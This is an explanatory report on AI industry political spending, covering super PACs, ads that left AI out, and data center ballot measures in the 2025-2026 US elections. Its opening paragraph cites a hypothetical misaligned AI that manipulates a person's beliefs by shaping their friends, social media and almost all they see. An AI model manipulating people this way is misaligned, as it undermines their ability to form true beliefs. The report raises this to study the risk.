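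One-sided exposure is harder to dismiss. In the earlier Bayesian example, nine conversations on the same side turned Ana's weak opinion into a firm one. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers a hypothetical AI that also influences a person's friends and social media, until it shapes almost everything that person sees. It argues that people rarely resist a belief held by many of those they trust, so they would not reliably end up believing what is true.

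Two months of covert arguments did not have that kind of effect, which is a reason to doubt that small slants add up quickly. But the participants could still read the news and talk to other people, and presumably heard opposing arguments that way. Someone who gets her news summaries, search answers and political explanations from one company's AI for five years would hear them less often. She might also trust the chatbot more by then, a possibility Chen and colleagues raise about long-term use.

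## AI companies' campaigns and what voters did

AI companies can influence the law without chatbots, by spending on political campaigns. In 2025 and 2026, they and their investors funded candidates and advertisements, as did people who wanted stricter rules. AI groups spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

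The public did not become more favorable toward AI during this time, and in November 2026 voters voted against data centers in almost every local ballot measure on them. This is weaker evidence than it seems that opinions on AI are hard to change, because many of the industry's advertisements never mentioned AI, while candidates and their allies spent heavily to attack data centers.

### Who paid and what they wanted

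Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors in federal filings, but some have a partner nonprofit that can advertise on issues without naming its donors. The table draws on Stan and on Jenkins (2026), *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Money |
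|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | About $140 million across the network |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million), its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without adequate federal ones | $80 million raised by June 2026 |
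| Meta's super PACs | Meta | The election of pro-AI candidates in the states | $65 million available |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | Support for candidates for California's legislature | $10 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Union members, AI safety researchers, current and former OpenAI employees | Opposition to Leading the Future | $285,000 spent on one House primary |

Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit in the Public First network on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The gift could still help campaigns indirectly, because covering a group's other work can free up its remaining donations for them.

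The AI industry funded both sides of the argument. OpenAI's president funded the largest campaign against state regulation, while some OpenAI employees funded a group that opposed that campaign. A rival company was the chief donor to the main campaign for safeguards.

### Advertisements that left AI out

By August 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded groups in *AI Super PACs* (2026). Its researchers told Jenkins that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. The collection does not include every digital advertisement, so the true proportion could be different, but reports from individual races are consistent with the researchers' account.

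In Texas, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in it, only a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. In the Illinois Democratic primaries, AI and crypto groups promised to fight the Trump administration and "only occasionally alluded to their industries", according to Fortune (2026).

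An advertisement like Gober's can get an ally elected to Congress without changing anyone's view of AI, because its success depends on whether Texas Republicans like a Trump conservative. A group with an unpopular position on AI also has good reason not to mention it, since voters who don't think about AI won't hold that position against the candidate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the spending made AI a more visible issue anyway.

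### Advertisements that argued for AI

Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, tried to change what people think. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Part of its campaign ran through social media influencers. WIRED reported that marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. According to excerpts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the campaign began with left-leaning women who posted about family life. One told her 412,000 followers that investing in American AI was important. She and another influencer labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't say who had paid for them.

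Build American AI also claimed a grassroots following, but it had built its mailing list mostly through paid advertisements, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*.

In August the group, which had about $50 million available, turned to data centers and announced a campaign that would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Its message, as Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) describes it, conceded a good deal to opponents. The group praised the governor of Texas for making companies pay for the infrastructure they use, and argued that new construction must benefit communities first.

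The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, had been advertising for longer. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) found that the coalition's advertisements in five states had received nearly 54 million views on YouTube by September. Some viewers were probably counted several times, and a view doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The advertisements claimed that data centers pay their own energy costs, which the Union of Concerned Scientists disputes.

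Candidates and their allies spent much more on the opposite message. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, report these totals for the general election, from the tracking firm AdImpact:

| Side | Spending on advertisements about data centers |
|---|---|
| Democrats | $140 million |
| Republicans | $28 million |
| Independents | $5 million |

Almost all of these advertisements were negative. AdImpact found none that made an overtly positive case for data centers, so its count presumably excluded the Data Center Coalition's YouTube campaign. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on the subject and Republicans spent nothing.

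### The races that drew the most money

By late May, AI and crypto groups had largely succeeded in getting their preferred candidates through the primaries, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). But a group can inflate its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The crypto industry's super PAC Fairshake, a model for the AI groups, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its spokesman could still advertise a success rate of about 92%.

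The AI groups spent the most on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. By Sledge's count, Leading the Future and Public First spent $21.3 million there, out of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries. Leading the Future wanted to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

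Bores came a close second. His defeat was a victory for Leading the Future but not for its position on regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The side that spent more lost, and no leading candidate opposed AI rules.

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

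In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night. The losers included Republicans funded by supporters of regulation and Republicans funded by its opponents, so a national swing probably explains more of these results than voters' views on AI do.

Ohio's Senate race came closer to a contest over AI infrastructure. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won. But the economy and the unpopularity of the president's party may have mattered more. Most of the outside technology money there came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million opposing Brown.

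### The data center ballots

Voters had begun restricting data centers before November. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI plans a $15 billion site, voted to give themselves a say over certain tax arrangements worth more than $10 million. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes the measure as the first of its kind.

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They chose to limit or oppose data centers in 40 of them, according to figures from the election site Ballotpedia in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a consultancy counted 45 measures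 and also found only one result in the industry's favour.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven. Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, along with zoning rules and requirements for public votes on large projects.

In most places, opponents of data centers had to vote yes. But Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes communities in Illinois, New Jersey and Nevada where voters rejected proposals that favoured data centers, so opponents there had to vote no. The results followed the substance of the question, whereas people with no real opinion might have leaned towards yes everywhere, or towards no as the cautious choice. This pattern is much firmer than the one in polls on pausing AI, where support halved when people saw a milder option.

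The places that voted were not typical, however. A measure usually reaches the ballot because local people are angry enough to organise, so 40 out of 41 overstates how likely the average American town would be to reject a project. Voters' main concerns were also local. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also cites local control. Someone can vote against a project near her home without having a view on how the government should test AI models.

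It is also unclear how hard the industry tried to win. No published total appears to separate spending for the November measures from spending against them. When Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban in June, the magazine Governing reported no formal opposition, and the developer had already said it would not get involved. If the same happened elsewhere in November, many voters will have heard mainly one side.

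The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, where voters rejected an amendment by 325 votes to 105. It would have required independent reviews, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved large developments. The amendment covered other businesses as well as data centers, and would not have affected the data center already under construction there.

The mayor argued that the amendment's requirements would be too expensive for a small city, so he did not have to persuade anyone to like data centers. A company could fight a popular AI bill the same way, though one small city is very little evidence that it would work.

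### Whether the advertisements led opinion or followed it

Because the advertising was so lopsided, the year's events have two opposite explanations. People may have held firm views that the industry's money couldn't change, or their views may have been easy to change and the much larger campaign against data centers changed them.

The timing supports the first reading. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that 77% of Americans were concerned that data centers would raise electricity costs, and that two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans would oppose one in their community. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that advertisements mentioned data centers 62 times in June and about 164 times in August. Spending on these advertisements from January to August was about $45 million. That total and AdImpact's later figure of $173 million cover different sets of races,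 but most of the money was evidently spent after the June poll.

Candidates in both parties seem to have based their advertisements on what voters already thought. The advertisements may still have strengthened voters' opposition, or reminded them of it just before they voted.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the industry's campaign. If opposition to data centers rose by 10 points in a state where the industry advertised, but would have risen by 12 without the advertising, the campaign would appear to have failed even though it reduced opposition by 2 points. Campaigns buy television advertising by region, so researchers could look for such an effect by comparing neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising.

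Even a clean result would concern advertising, whether or not AI made the videos, rather than conversations with an AI.

The Tech Oversight Project, citing research by the Midas Project, also alleges that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site whose AI bots posed as reporters to find damaging information about the industry's critics. If the allegation is true, someone used AI deceptively in a dispute over AI policy, but to gather material on opponents. The persuasion experiments raise a different concern, that chatbots could sway voters by discussing regulation with them.

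### Influence that doesn't need the public

The industry's spending could succeed without changing any voter's mind about AI. According to White, much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI safety bill, though she might also notice that Public First spent nearly twice as much defending him.

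Campaign spending can also buy goodwill with politicians. In the Florida governor's race, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support the Republican frontrunner, Byron Donalds. According to Jenkins, its opponent Public First also ran advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws. Such an override is one of Leading the Future's main aims, so its support for Donalds makes more sense as an attempt to be on good terms with the next governor than as an attempt to persuade voters.

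So far, the politicians who have visibly changed position have mostly moved towards the public. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania declared his state "all in on AI" in 2025, and a year later he was calling for new guardrails. Husted, who had championed data centers in Ohio, introduced a bill to protect households from the higher electricity rates they can cause, although he denied changing his position.

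These are responses to a prominent issue with visible costs. Leading the Future's main goal, a national framework that overrides state AI laws, is more technical and gets less attention, so legislators have more freedom to side with donors on it. A vote on such a bill in the new Congress would show what the group's spending achieved better than the election results do.
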